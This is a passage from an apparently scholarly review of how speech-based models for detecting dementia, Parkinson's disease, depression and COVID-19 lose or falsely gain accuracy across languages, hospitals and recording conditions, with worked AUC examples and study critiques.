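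Translation also creates a risk that the training and test data overlap. When Hindi was the test language, the training data included English and Arabic versions of the same picture descriptions. Abdelhalim and colleagues write that they kept participants from appearing in both training and test data. If they did not apply this rule across translations, even the scores in the third column are too high.

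Other papers use "cross-language" in the same loose way. Choi and colleagues trained and tested their models on English, Korean and Mandarin speakers together, and the best model classified 83.5% of them correctly. About three quarters of the participants spoke English, so we can't tell much from this average about accuracy in Korean or Mandarin.

### Parkinson's disease in a new language

Parkinson's disease impairs the control of movement and often makes speech quieter, flatter in pitch and less precise. Because these changes come from muscle control rather than word choice, they might look similar in every language. Favaro, Moro-Velázquez and colleagues (2023) found some support for this in *Multilingual evaluation of interpretable biomarkers to represent language and speech patterns*. Pitch variation and several measures of pauses separated patients from healthy controls across six datasets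 in English, Italian, German, Czech and two varieties of Spanish.

Some early transfer tests were encouraging. *Phonetic relevance and phonemic grouping of speech in the automatic detection* reports accuracies of 85% to 94% within a corpus and 75% to 82% between corpora. Klempíř and Krupička (2024), in *Analyzing Wav2Vec 1.0 Embeddings for Cross-Database Parkinson's Disease Detection*, found no significant drop in AUC for some pairs of databases.

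A newer study, *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?* (Kopar, Gijsen and colleagues, 2026), gives more reason for caution. The researchers trained models on Spanish, German or Czech speakers and tested them on the other two languages. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 16.3 percentage points lower than within the original corpus. They also tested models on different Spanish speakers recorded under different conditions, and that alone lowered the average by 12.5 points. The two figures cover different tasks and vary widely between models, so the 3.8-point difference between them doesn't measure the effect of language. But a change of speakers and recording conditions can evidently cause a large drop by itself.

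The signal that did transfer was not specific to Parkinson's disease. Kopar and colleagues applied their models to a separate group of Germans doing cognitive tests, some with Parkinson's disease and some with dementia. Only nine of 540 combinations of model, training data and task separated the Parkinson's patients from healthy controls even moderately well, and none of those nine distinguished Parkinson's disease from dementia. The groups were small (18 people with Parkinson's disease and 36 with dementia), so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. Most Parkinson's studies compare patients only with healthy people, so they would not detect this problem.

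### Missed patients and a misplaced threshold

Hernandez, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Dysarthria Detection in Parkinson's Disease*, used recordings of people repeating "pa-ta-ka" as fast as they could. They trained models on patients and healthy controls in two languages and only healthy controls in a third, then tested them on the third. This is easier than recording patients in every language, but if every Czech speaker in the training data is healthy, a model can learn to treat Czech as a sign of health.

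The results fit that explanation. The researchers set the threshold to detect at least 90% of patients in the training data, but in the new language the models detected only 20% to 60% of patients, while correctly classifying 79% to 99% of healthy people. When the researchers trained and tested the models within one language, the models detected 88% to 93% of patients but correctly classified only 31% to 55% of healthy people.

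Despite the missed patients, the average of sensitivity and specificity across all the models and languages was only slightly lower in the new language (about 64%) than within a language (66%). The models were not very good in either case, and most of the change was in where the threshold fell. A new threshold could fix much of that, but a clinic would need data from some local patients to choose it.

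A simple classifier trained on the healthy speakers identified the patients' language 96% of the time, even though everyone was repeating the same syllables, "pa-ta-ka". Speakers of different languages may say these syllables with different rhythms. However, each language came from a different dataset, so the classifier may have detected differences between the recordings rather than between the languages.

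### Do tasks with less language transfer better?

If language causes the drop in accuracy, holding a vowel such as "aah" should transfer better than reading a text. Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Language Orthogonalization of Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Parkinson's Detection*, compared three tasks in Spanish, German and Czech. Like Hernandez and colleagues, they included healthy speakers of the test language in the training data. Before any correction for language, the average F1 scores were:

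| Task | F1 in the new language |
|---|---|
| Held vowel | 0.53 |
| Repeated syllables | 0.59 |
| Reading aloud | 0.43 |

Reading scored worst, as you would expect if the change of language lowers accuracy. All three scores are poor, though, because the test had about five patients for every healthy control, and flagging everyone would give an F1 of about 0.91. The ranking of the tasks may also result from the training data. A full sentence makes the language easier to recognise, which here would push a model towards calling the speaker healthy. Reading might not have come last if the training data had included no speakers of the new language.

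A task can also lose little accuracy in a new language because its accuracy was already low. In *Does Language Matter for Early Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech?* (2025), most systems were near chance on held vowels and did better when people described a picture. Kopar and colleagues found that vowels were unreliable even when the language stayed the same. When they tested on a second recording of the same people in the same session, accuracy fell by about four points on average for vowels but hardly changed for syllables and reading.

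Lim, Chiu and colleagues (2024), in *A cross-language speech model for detection of Parkinson's disease*, reported an even larger advantage for longer speech. They trained and tested their model on Korean and Taiwanese speakers together, so neither language was new to the model. The AUC was 0.90 when the Korean speakers read longer texts, but 0.56 when their recordings were short, including held vowels and repeated syllables. The comparison is imperfect because the Taiwanese speakers read the same 500-character passage in both cases. Age was also a possible input to the model, and in the longer-text test, patients averaged 71 years old and controls 45. Among participants aged 40 and over, the AUC for longer texts was 0.83.

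Fixed sentences may be a reasonable compromise. *Phonetic relevance and phonemic grouping of speech in the automatic detection* found that they gave more accurate and consistent results than free speech or repeated syllables. *Robust and language-independent acoustic features in Parkinson's disease* recommends combining a held vowel with a sentence, which worked better than either task alone. But it could compare nationalities only on vowels, because the available datasets shared no sentence task.

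## What does a change of language do to the signals a model relies on?

A change of language can make a diagnostic model less accurate in two ways. It can raise or lower a measurement for everyone, sick or healthy, which leaves the model's threshold in the wrong place. It can also change how the disease affects the measurement, in which case moving the threshold won't help. Either problem can arise at almost any step between the recording and the diagnosis.

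### A misplaced threshold or a lost signal

Suppose a model uses one feature that averages 0 in healthy people and 1.2 in sick people, and is normally distributed in both groups with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between a random sick person and a random healthy one then averages 1.2, with a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is therefore Φ(1.2/√2) = 0.80, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. At a threshold of 0.6, halfway between the two averages, sensitivity and specificity are both Φ(0.6) = 0.73.

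The table shows what could happen in a new language if the threshold stays at 0.6:

| In the new language | AUC | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Everyone scores 1.0 higher | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| The disease has no effect on the feature | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| The disease lowers the feature by 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.27 |

If everyone scores 1.0 higher, the model ranks people as well as before but flags two thirds of healthy people. Raising the threshold to 1.6 would fix the error completely. A clinic could detect the shift by testing only healthy speakers of the new language, who would average 1.0 instead of 0.

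If the effect of the disease disappears or reverses in the new language, healthy speakers still look the same as in the training language, so only a test on local patients would reveal the failure. If a reversal lowered the AUC to 0.20, inverting the scores would raise it to 0.80, but nobody would know to do this without data from those patients.

### Pitch, rhythm and pauses

*Speech impairment in a large sample of patients with multiple system atrophy* compared Czech and Italian speakers with and without multiple system atrophy, a disease that resembles Parkinson's. Patients did worse than healthy controls on all 12 measures of speech. But Czech speakers also had a flatter pitch than Italian speakers, whether or not they were ill. Flat pitch is a sign of the disease, so a threshold chosen for Italians would probably flag too many healthy Czechs.

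The effect of the disease also differed between the two groups. Imprecise consonants were better at distinguishing patients in Czech, while the dynamics of articulation were better in Italian. Differences other than language may partly explain this, since the Italians were also slower at repeating syllables, a task that contains no words.

Parkinson's disease may barely affect some speech features in Mandarin. Studies in non-tonal languages have found that the disease changes how much pitch and loudness vary during reading. *Acoustic assessment in mandarin-speaking Parkinson's disease patients and disease progression monitoring* suggests that these measures are less sensitive in Mandarin because speakers need the four tones to convey meaning, and patients may largely preserve them. If so, a model trained on English speech to detect the disease from flat pitch would lose much of its signal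 in Mandarin, and changing the threshold wouldn't restore it.

Pauses seem less tied to a particular language. Pérez-Toro and colleagues measured the energy of the sound in 25-millisecond windows and counted the quiet stretches as pauses, which requires no knowledge of the words. Some of their other timing features depend more on the language, such as the number of voiced segments (stretches in which the vocal cords vibrate) per second. Sounds such as "s" and "t" interrupt the vibration, so the normal rate will depend on how often a language uses them.

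Speech rate in words per minute also depends on how much meaning a language puts into each word. Bengali expresses "I was seeing" as the single word *dekhchhilām*. A Bengali speaker could therefore convey the same content at the same pace as an English speaker but in fewer, longer words. Dementia may still slow Bengali speakers down. Bose, Dash and colleagues (2021), in *Connected Speech Characteristics of Bengali Speakers With Alzheimer's Disease*, recorded six patients and eight healthy controls telling the story of a wordless picture book. The patients averaged 60 words per minute and the controls 136. An English threshold for words per minute might therefore be wrong for Bengali, even though speech rate is still a useful signal.

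### Transcripts and word classes

A model that uses words needs a transcript, and researchers may produce it differently in each language. In Pérez-Toro's study, the English transcripts followed a detailed convention for recording spoken language, while speech-recognition software produced the Spanish ones and people then corrected them. In their Parkinson's disease study, Lim and colleagues used Google's speech-to-text service for both Korean and Taiwanese speakers.

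If speech recognition software garbles more words in one language, even healthy speakers' vocabulary will look unusual. The software can also leave out repetitions and hesitations, which removes some of the evidence that separates patients from controls.

The next step, counting types of words, relies on the types meaning the same thing in both languages. "The day" is two words in English, one of them a noun, but in Bengali it is one word, *dinta*, because the article is a suffix. Nouns will therefore tend to make up a larger share of words in Bengali for everyone. Pérez-Toro and colleagues also calculated the share of nouns among content words only (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), which should reduce this problem.

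Some word categories don't exist in the new language. Bayat, Santai and colleagues (2024), in *Language Abnormalities in Alzheimer's Disease Arise from Reduced Informativeness*, found that English-speaking patients used fewer prepositions than healthy controls. Bengali has no prepositions, so every speaker would score zero on this measure and its AUC would be 0.5. Bengali instead has postpositions, which do a similar job but follow the noun. Counting those might not help, since they made up 9% of the patients' words and 8% of the controls' in Bose's study.

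Errors in verb endings may be another lost signal. Several studies of English speakers with Alzheimer's disease report them, although others do not. All 14 of Bose's participants inflected every verb correctly, so counting these errors could not have helped tell the participants apart.

A model trained on English can also miss signs that exist only in the new language. Bengali patients used case endings, which mark a noun's role in the sentence, on 39% of nouns with a single ending, compared with 72% for controls. *An integrative NLP framework identifies multilevel linguistic phenotypes of schizophrenia across tasks* found that Japanese patients with schizophrenia used fewer case particles, small words with a similar function. English has no equivalent word class, so a model could not have learned this sign from English.

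### Word meanings

Pérez-Toro and colleagues measured how specific a word is by its position in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. The more steps between a word and the top concept, "entity", the more specific the word is. WordNet was originally an English resource, so a Spanish word needs a link to the right concept to have a position. Missing or wrong links could make a speaker's vocabulary look more or less specific than it is.

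They used fastText, which represents each word as a list of 300 numbers, to measure how much the meaning changes between neighbouring words. The English and Spanish versions were trained separately, each on web pages and Wikipedia articles in its own language. The individual numbers don't correspond between the two versions, but the distances between words can still be compared. However, the typical distance may differ between Spanish and English, and the model treats both as being on the same scale.

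Counting the ideas people express can avoid some of these mismatches. Fraser, Linz and colleagues (2019), in *Multilingual Prediction of Alzheimer's Disease Through Domain Adaptation and Concept-Based Language Modelling*, turned descriptions of the Cookie Theft picture into lists of what people mentioned, using separate English and French keywords. "A boy is standing on a stool" and its French translation both became BOY, STOOL.

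Models that used what people mentioned did better on French speakers when trained on 550 English samples than on 57 French ones. Models that used only the order in which people mentioned things did worse with English training. French grammar may be part of the reason, since "cookie jar" becomes *boîte à biscuits*, with the jar first.

A later study, *Generalizability of digital speech and language assessments in MCI/mild AD* (De Lillo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), supports the idea that the content of a picture description remains informative across languages. It analysed 244 Danish, German, Dutch and Spanish speakers with Alzheimer's disease or milder impairment. In every language, those who described more of the objects in the picture tended to have better MMSE scores, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.42. The study had no healthy controls, so it did not test whether this measure can distinguish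 impaired speakers from healthy ones.

### Scaling and the classifier

Before training, researchers usually put features on a common scale. Pérez-Toro and colleagues converted each value x into a z-score, (x − m) / s, where m and s are the average and standard deviation of the English training group. They applied the same m and s to the Chilean speakers. If healthy Spanish speakers differ from English speakers by one standard deviation on some feature, the formula preserves that difference, and the model may mistake it for a sign of disease or health.

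Using the new group's own average removes the shift only if that group has the same mix of sick and healthy people as the training group. In the worked example, half the training group is sick, so its average equals the threshold of 0.6. If everyone in the new language scores 1.0 higher and only 10% of the people tested are sick, their average is 1.12. A threshold at that average would flag 86% of sick people and 45% of healthy people, which means fewer false alarms than before but still far too many.

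The effect of a shift on the AUC depends on the classifier. Some models multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. In these models, if the new language raises a feature by the same amount for everyone, all the scores change equally, so the ranking and the AUC stay the same.

Decision trees, which formed part of Pérez-Toro's model, instead apply a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a feature exceeds 0.6. A tree with only that test would have an AUC of 0.73 in the training language. If everyone scored 1.0 higher, its AUC would fall to 0.64, and if everyone scored 3.0 higher, it would be about 0.50, because nearly everyone would get the same result. The disease would still affect the feature as much as before, so an AUC at chance doesn't prove that the signal is gone. Recovering the signal in this case would require rescaling the feature, because changing the final threshold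 would do nothing.

### Do patients use more pronouns or fewer?

English speakers with Alzheimer's disease tend to overuse pronouns, saying "he" or "it" where a healthy person would name someone or something. Bose and colleagues found the opposite in Bengali, where personal pronouns made up 5% of the patients' words and 10% of the controls'. No patient used significantly more of them than the controls did.

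The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen patient had a higher share of pronouns than a randomly chosen control only about 13% of the time. A model that treated frequent pronouns as a sign of dementia would therefore have had an AUC of roughly 0.13 on these speakers, lower than in the reversed case of the worked example.

The proposed explanation is that Bengali speakers can leave out a subject when the context makes it clear. After naming a boy, one participant continued with the equivalent of "Deeply loved his two pets". In English, a speaker who can't find a noun still has to supply a subject, and a pronoun is an easy choice.

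This evidence is suggestive but weak. The p-value for the share of pronouns was 0.023, above the stricter limit of 0.012 that the researchers set to allow for multiple comparisons. The patients may also have approached the task differently. One of them mostly named things in the pictures ("A boy", "Another room") instead of telling a story, and a list has few pronouns in any language.

Persian speakers can leave out subjects too, yet Bayat and colleagues found that Persian-speaking patients used more pronouns than healthy controls. The correlation between pronoun use and having Alzheimer's disease was 0.56 among 52 Persian speakers and 0.35 among 184 English speakers. Being able to drop a pronoun therefore doesn't seem to be enough to reverse the pattern. The tasks also differed. The Persian and English speakers described the Cookie Theft picture, whereas Bose's participants told a longer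 story.

Bayat and colleagues also report identifying Persian-speaking patients with Alzheimer's disease with 92.3% accuracy, using features chosen from English data. They fitted a new classifier to the Persian speakers, so the result shows that many of the same features are useful in both languages, but it does not show that an English-trained model would work in Persian.

A single count of pronouns can also hide changes in the use of particular types. Bittner, Frankenberg and Schröder (2022), in *Changes in Pronoun Use a Decade before Clinical Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Dementia*, compared six German speakers who later developed dementia with six who did not. They examined nine types of pronoun and found differences in three, including one specific to German, for which an English model would have no feature.

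The direction of an effect can vary in other diseases as well. *Speech disturbances in schizophrenia* (Parola, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested 14 automated measures of speech coherence on transcripts from 187 patients and 200 controls. Some measures indicated lower coherence in German and Chinese patients but higher coherence in Danish patients. Only one of the 14 generalised robustly across the samples. Differences in symptoms and backgrounds may have contributed, so language is only one possible cause.

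### The same transcripts in English and Filipino

The effect of language is hard to isolate when each language is represented by a different group of speakers. *Forgotten Words* (Floresca, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore used translations of 2,000 English transcripts from DementiaBank, the database that contains the Pitt corpus. Half of the transcripts came from people with dementia. Translators put each one into Filipino by hand, giving 4,000 transcripts in total, with the same speaker, clinic and diagnosis in both versions. They were told to keep repetitions, hesitations and false starts, which translation software tends to smooth out.

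The researchers trained five models to detect dementia from the English transcripts. Four were language models already trained on large collections of text, and the fifth used only the frequencies of words and word pairs. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for dementia and the F1 for healthy speakers. A coin toss would score about 0.5, and labeling everyone as having dementia would score 0.33.

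| Model | Language of its earlier training text | New English transcripts | Filipino transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | English | 0.952 | 0.455 |
| NeoBERT | English | 0.952 | 0.617 |
| Word counts | None | 0.930 | 0.649 |
| RoBERTa-Tagalog | Filipino | 0.951 | 0.934 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 100 languages | 0.948 | 0.936 |

NeoBERT is a newer design than BERT, but in Filipino it did far worse than the two models whose earlier training included Filipino text. It even scored slightly below the word-count model. That model had learned only from English transcripts, so it must have relied on whatever the English and Filipino versions shared, perhaps borrowed English words or fillers such as "uh".

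BERT's errors look like the result of a misplaced threshold. It flagged all of the Filipino dementia transcripts but also about 88% of the healthy ones. When the researchers trained on Filipino and tested on English, the four language models instead missed between 34% and 55% of the dementia transcripts, while their published accuracies imply that they correctly classified nearly all the healthy ones.

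Floresca and colleagues conclude that BERT did not transfer a meaningful distinction between the groups. But they report no AUCs, and the error counts alone can't show whether BERT lost the signal or only put the threshold in the wrong place. BERT flagged practically every patient and 88% of healthy people. If its scores were distributed as in the worked example, those rates would imply an AUC above 0.9, and a new threshold could correct most of the errors.

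The high scores also warrant some caution, because about nine tenths of the Filipino test transcripts were translations of English ones in the training data. That overlap could inflate the scores of XLM-RoBERTa and RoBERTa-Tagalog if they matched the translations to the English originals, but it makes BERT's failure more striking.

The translations may also have added clues. All five models scored higher when trained and tested in Filipino (0.97 to 0.99) than in English (0.93 to 0.95). A translation can't contain information about the speaker's health that was missing from the original, unless the translator adds it. Translators who knew which transcripts came from patients might, for example, have made the hesitations more obvious.

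The Filipino transcripts are translations, like the Arabic and Hindi ones that Abdelhalim and colleagues used, so they can test how a model handles the language but not how dementia affects the people who speak it. A real Filipino patient might drop pronouns, switch between Filipino and English mid-sentence, or hesitate in different places. Transcripts also leave out pitch and most of the timing. The experiment would therefore miss a signal that disappears or reverses in Filipino speech, even with careful translation.

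## Can a model mistake recording conditions for disease?

Yes, and researchers have found signs of this in several widely used datasets. A model that has learned to detect a humming ventilator in the patients' room does no better than chance at a site where everyone is recorded in the same room. If patients were instead recorded in quiet homes and controls in a noisy hall, the model would rank controls as more likely to be ill than patients, and its AUC would fall below 0.5, which is worse than chance.

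### Silence in the Pitt corpus

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested the Pitt corpus for this problem in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language.) They trained wav2vec 2.0, a large pre-trained speech model, to detect Alzheimer's disease from up to 35 seconds of each recording, then repeated this using only the silences, which they cut out and joined together.

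For comparison, they used Mandarin recordings from a Shanghai hospital and two competition datasets, ADReSS and ADReSSo. The organisers of the competitions had taken recordings from the Pitt corpus, removed noise and evened out the volume. These were the accuracies:

| Dataset | Whole recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, cleaned by Liu and colleagues | 82.0% | 63.1% |
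| ADReSS | 80.7% | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | 61.3% |
| Mandarin | 81.0% | 57.3% |

Removing noise cut the model's accuracy from 98.9% to 63.1%, so the model must have relied mostly on background sound. Long pauses can be a real sign of dementia, but removing noise doesn't shorten them, so their length doesn't explain the drop. An accuracy of 63.1% isn't evidence of skill, because 168 of the 267 participants were patients, and calling everyone a patient would be right about 63% of the time.

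Liu and colleagues also trained a model on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech. It correctly classified the person being interviewed 83.1% of the time, compared with 64.1% in the Mandarin data. The background noise that both voices shared is a more likely explanation than any difference in how interviewers talk to someone with dementia, because the model had learned only from participants' voices.

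This casts doubt on some of the high accuracies published for the original Pitt recordings, including one of 94.2%. Models that used only the sound of the cleaned competition recordings were typically right 73% to 79% of the time.

### Cues in the file format

Liu and colleagues treated the low silence-only scores on the competition data as normal, but their silence-only score of 61.3% on ADReSSo is higher than chance would usually produce. The dataset was almost evenly split, so random guessing on 235 recordings would score between 44% and 56% in 19 out of 20 tests.

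In *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets*, Gauder and colleagues (2024) used ADReSSo recordings of 81 patients and 77 controls. They trained models on wav2vec 2.0's internal representations and on MFCCs, a standard set of numbers that describe the shape of the sound spectrum. Using only the parts of the recordings without speech, the models reached an average AUC of up to 0.66, and 0.75 in a second dataset of 39 Chilean Spanish speakers.

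File format could explain some of the AUC of 0.66, but probably not all of it. In ADReSSo, 16 controls and no patients had mp3 files with a different bit-rate mode, a setting that controls how the file is compressed. A model that recognised only those 16 files would have an AUC of about 0.60. The models may also have missed the difference, because its clearest trace was at 14 to 16 kHz, above the frequencies they received.

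The Chilean files differed even more between the groups:

| File format | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| 11 kHz sampling rate | 16 | 2 |
| 48 kHz sampling rate | 5 | 5 |
| 44.1 kHz sampling rate | 0 | 11 |

Ranking people by file format alone, in the order of the table, would give an AUC of 0.90. Gauder and colleagues converted every file to the lowest sampling rate before training, but this can't remove other differences between the recording devices, such as microphone quality.

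The models usually did better on speech than on non-speech, which suggests the voices contained useful information too. Gauder and colleagues warn that the speech results could still reflect recording conditions, because a recording device may leave a stronger trace on speech than on silence. They also think such cues partly explain the excellent results of their earlier model.

### Does removing the noise solve the problem?

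Noise removal worked well for Liu and colleagues but less reliably for Gauder and colleagues. In ADReSSo, neither the organisers' noise removal nor that of Gauder's team consistently lowered the non-speech scores, and one method raised the score of the wav2vec 2.0 model. In the Chilean data, noise removal helped only after Gauder's team had evened out the volume, and the two steps together brought the scores close to chance.

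Cleaning can also make a model worse on new recordings. In *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026) trained models on the original Pitt recordings and on cleaned versions of them. They tested the models on the Lu corpus, a separate set of recordings in which 27 patients and 29 controls describe the Cookie Theft picture in English. Their main model did best when trained on the original recordings, with a macro-F1 of 0.745. Cleaning the training and test recordings in the same way worked better than cleaning only the training recordings, but worse than no cleaning.

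This is surprising if models trained on the original recordings learn mainly from the background noise, since that cue should be useless in another dataset. Perhaps Sun's model also learned real signs of dementia, or perhaps noise and diagnosis are correlated in the Lu corpus as well. With only 56 test recordings, some of the differences between the versions could be due to chance.

Sun and colleagues also gave the original and cleaned Pitt recordings to Kimi-Audio, a general-purpose model that accepts sound, without training it for the task. Both versions contain the same people saying the same words, but the published F1 scores imply that cleaning raised the model's sensitivity from 61% to about 87% and its false positive rate from 26% to about 66%. A clinic whose software filters out noise could therefore get very different results from one that uses raw recordings, even if their patients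 are the same.

### Classrooms, clinics and other diseases

Autism researchers knew of this problem a decade before Liu's study. *Classifying Language-Related Developmental Disorders from Speech Cues* (Bone, Chaspari and colleagues, 2013) used recordings of French-speaking children imitating sentences. The typically developing children were recorded in school classrooms, while those with autism or a language disorder were recorded in two clinics.

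Bone and colleagues noticed a distinctive echo in the classroom recordings. They tried to separate typical children from the others using only the average sound energy below 400 Hz, which they argue mainly reflects the room. This identified 79.7% of children correctly (averaging over the two groups), compared with 92.8% for a standard model with 6,373 features. Patterns of pitch and timing, which should depend less on the room, gave 73.4%. The two groups' speech did seem to differ, but probably by less than the 92.8% suggested.

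*All I Hear is Noise* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) reports silence-only tests on more datasets. The table shows the range of F1 scores across three feature sets, before any noise removal. Each score is an average over the two groups, weighted by group size.

| Dataset | Speakers | Whole recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO (dysarthria, a motor speech disorder) | 15 | 0.72 to 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.90 |
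| DAIC-WOZ (depression) | 275 | 0.66 to 0.75 | 0.66 to 0.74 |
| NeuroVoz (Parkinson's disease) | 112 | 0.69 to 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.71 |
| MDVR-KCL (Parkinson's disease) | 37 | 0.74 to 0.87 | 0.46 to 0.59 |

The TORGO result looks the most alarming, but the test set had only about three speakers. In DAIC-WOZ, calling everyone healthy would score about 0.66, so even the models given whole interviews had little skill. MDVR-KCL shows no clear sign of the problem in these tests.

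NeuroVoz is more puzzling because its creators report using the same equipment and surroundings for everyone. Noise removal lowered the silence-only scores to between 0.48 and 0.62, which could mean that some background difference remained. But breathing and other faint sounds from the speaker may also count as silence, and Parkinson's disease might affect them. Jouaiti and Ma acknowledge that their tests don't identify where the cues come from.

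### When the language is the shortcut

Language can mislead a model as the humming ventilator did if speakers of one language are more likely to be patients in the training data. Han, Xia and colleagues (2022) created this situation on purpose in *Sounds of COVID-19*. They used a phone app to collect coughs, breathing and a spoken sentence from people who reported their COVID-19 test results. Their main model used only English speakers, with similar ages and sexes in the positive and negative groups, and had an AUC of 0.71.

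They then replaced some of the English speakers with Italian speakers, most of whom had tested positive. In the new test set, 48 of the 100 infected people spoke Italian, but only two of the 100 uninfected people did. An earlier version of the paper, *Sounds of COVID-19* (2021), gives the AUCs for the biased data:

| Sounds used | Main model, English speakers only | Biased model, everyone | Biased model, English speakers |
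|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Cough | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Breathing | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| All three | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Only the voice model improved, as you would expect if it had learned to recognise Italian, because coughs and breathing contain no speech. A model that classified these 200 people only by whether they were speaking Italian would have an AUC of 0.73.

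The biased model made serious errors in both language groups, despite the overall improvement from 0.71 to 0.77. Among English speakers, its sensitivity was 25%, compared with 65% for the main model. Among Italian speakers, it flagged 98% of the recordings from infected people, but also all six recordings from the two uninfected people. Researchers can accidentally create a similar problem by pooling data, as with the five depression datasets of Polak and colleagues.

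### Who joins the study

Even with good recordings, the way people join a study can make a model look better than it is. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, analysed recordings that the UK government had collected from 67,842 people with laboratory test results. Their best model's AUC was 0.846, but it fell to 0.619 when they compared infected and uninfected people of the same age and gender with the same symptoms.

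Many participants had taken a test because they felt ill, while others came from a survey that tested people whether or not they had symptoms. As a result, 96% of the infected participants had symptoms, compared with 27% of the uninfected ones. Asking people whether they had any symptoms would give an AUC of 0.85, about the same as the audio model. Coppock and colleagues assumed that in a more typical population, 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people have symptoms. In that population, the same question would give an AUC of only 0.73.

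A cough is a real effect of COVID-19, so it isn't a shortcut in the way a ventilator's hum is, but the recruitment made it look more informative than it would be elsewhere. The model may also have picked up something beyond the reported symptoms, since 0.619 is still above chance, but Coppock and colleagues attribute some of that performance to differences they had not measured.

They also simulated a general population in which 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. A model that used symptoms, age and gender had an AUC of 0.757 in this population, and adding the audio raised it to 0.787. So the recordings added a little information, but far less than one might infer from the original AUC of 0.846.

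### Same language, different hospital

A study of depression in two German cities shows that the accuracy of speech models can vary widely even within one language. Menne, Dörr and colleagues (2026), in *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, asked people in Aachen and Oldenburg to talk about a positive and a negative event in their lives. Everyone spoke German and heard the same recorded instructions. In an earlier study, the Aachen team's best speech model had an AUC of 0.93 on that study's participants. The new model, trained in Aachen and tested on 39 people in Oldenburg, had an AUC of 0.63.

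These were different models, so the gap does not exactly measure the effect of changing hospitals. The new model flagged 19 of the 20 depressed people in Oldenburg but also 13 of the 19 healthy ones. A model that used only age, sex and years of education did about as well, with an AUC of 0.67. When the researchers removed the influence of age and education from the speech features, the AUC fell to 0.59, which is consistent with guessing at random.

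The hospital in Aachen recorded the speech on an iPad, and the one in Oldenburg used a Samsung tablet. The Oldenburg participants were also more than ten years older on average, and the patients among them had milder depression.

One of the features even pointed in opposite directions. Shimmer measures how much the loudness of the voice varies from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next. These were the averages when people talked about a negative event:

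| Hospital | Healthy controls | Depressed patients |
|---|---|---|
| Aachen | 12.7% | 14.7% |
| Oldenburg | 16.9% | 14.7% |

A model trained on recordings from Aachen would learn that high shimmer is a sign of depression, but in Oldenburg high shimmer was more common in healthy people. Menne and colleagues attribute this difference to recording conditions. But a different tablet should affect patients and controls alike, and the patients' average shimmer was the same in both cities. Something else must have differed too, perhaps the severity of the patients' depression.

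Menne and colleagues consider timing features more reliable, and patients did pause for longer in total when the two hospitals' data were combined. But not every timing feature was stable between hospitals. People with more severe depression tended to speak in longer stretches in Aachen but shorter ones in Oldenburg, at least when talking about a negative event.

### Language and site change together

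Most tests between languages, including those of Rybner, Hernandez and Pérez-Toro, also change the site and the recording conditions. Pérez-Toro's English recordings, for instance, date from the 1980s. The clinics may also diagnose patients differently, and their patients may have had different amounts of schooling.

Researchers can often account for a difference in age by comparing people of the same age. They can't do this for the recording site if all the English speakers come from one site and all the Spanish speakers from another. Adding more people from the same two sites would make the estimate of the drop more precise, but it would not show how much of the drop language caused. The results from Aachen and Oldenburg, like Kopar's tests on two sets of Spanish recordings, suggest that the site alone could cause much of it.

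Recording conditions can also inflate a model's score in a new language. If patients have noisier recordings than controls in both countries, a model could use the noise to tell the groups apart in both languages and seem to transfer well. This is a realistic worry because most of the patients' recordings in the Chilean files that Gauder and colleagues examined had a low sampling rate, while most of the controls' did not. A good score in a new language is therefore weak evidence of a shared sign of disease unless someone has checked the recording conditions.

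In Pérez-Toro's results, this risk is greater for timing than for word choice. People had corrected the transcripts, so background noise is unlikely to explain why word choice did badly in Spanish. But the software detected pauses as quiet stretches in the recording, and a noisy room can hide a pause. If noise levels differed between patients and controls, some of the apparent advantage of timing could come from room noise rather than disease.

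## How do culture, schooling and diagnostic practice differ between the groups compared?

A healthy person in one place can get the same cognitive test score as a dementia patient in another. *Mini-Mental State Examination among lower educational levels and illiterates* (Brucki and Nitrini, 2010) reports results for 65 adults in the Brazilian Amazon who had no neurological complaints and averaged about one year of schooling. Their mean MMSE score was 19.8 out of 30, close to the mean of 20.0 for the English-speaking Alzheimer's patients in Pérez-Toro's study.

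Researchers often use such scores to decide who counts as a patient. The picture that participants are asked to describe may also be more familiar in one country than in another. A model can therefore lose accuracy in a new language group for reasons that have little to do with language.

### The same diagnosis, different patients

The Pitt study began before neurologists published standard criteria for Alzheimer's disease in 1984. Its researchers counted people as patients if their thinking and daily functioning had clearly and progressively declined and their MMSE score was abnormal. The neurologists in Chile followed updated procedures based on the later criteria. Some Pitt patients may have had another kind of dementia that the Chilean neurologists would have ruled out.

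The Chilean patients' average MMSE score of 22.1 was about half a standard deviation higher than that of the English-speaking patients. Pérez-Toro and colleagues did not match the patients on this score because the cutoff for dementia differs between the two populations. That is sensible, but it leaves the true difference in severity unclear. If healthy Chileans score two points lower than healthy Americans, for example, the Chilean patients had declined by about four points less than the American ones, rather than by the two-point difference in raw scores. Scores for healthy controls would help settle this, but the study doesn't report any.

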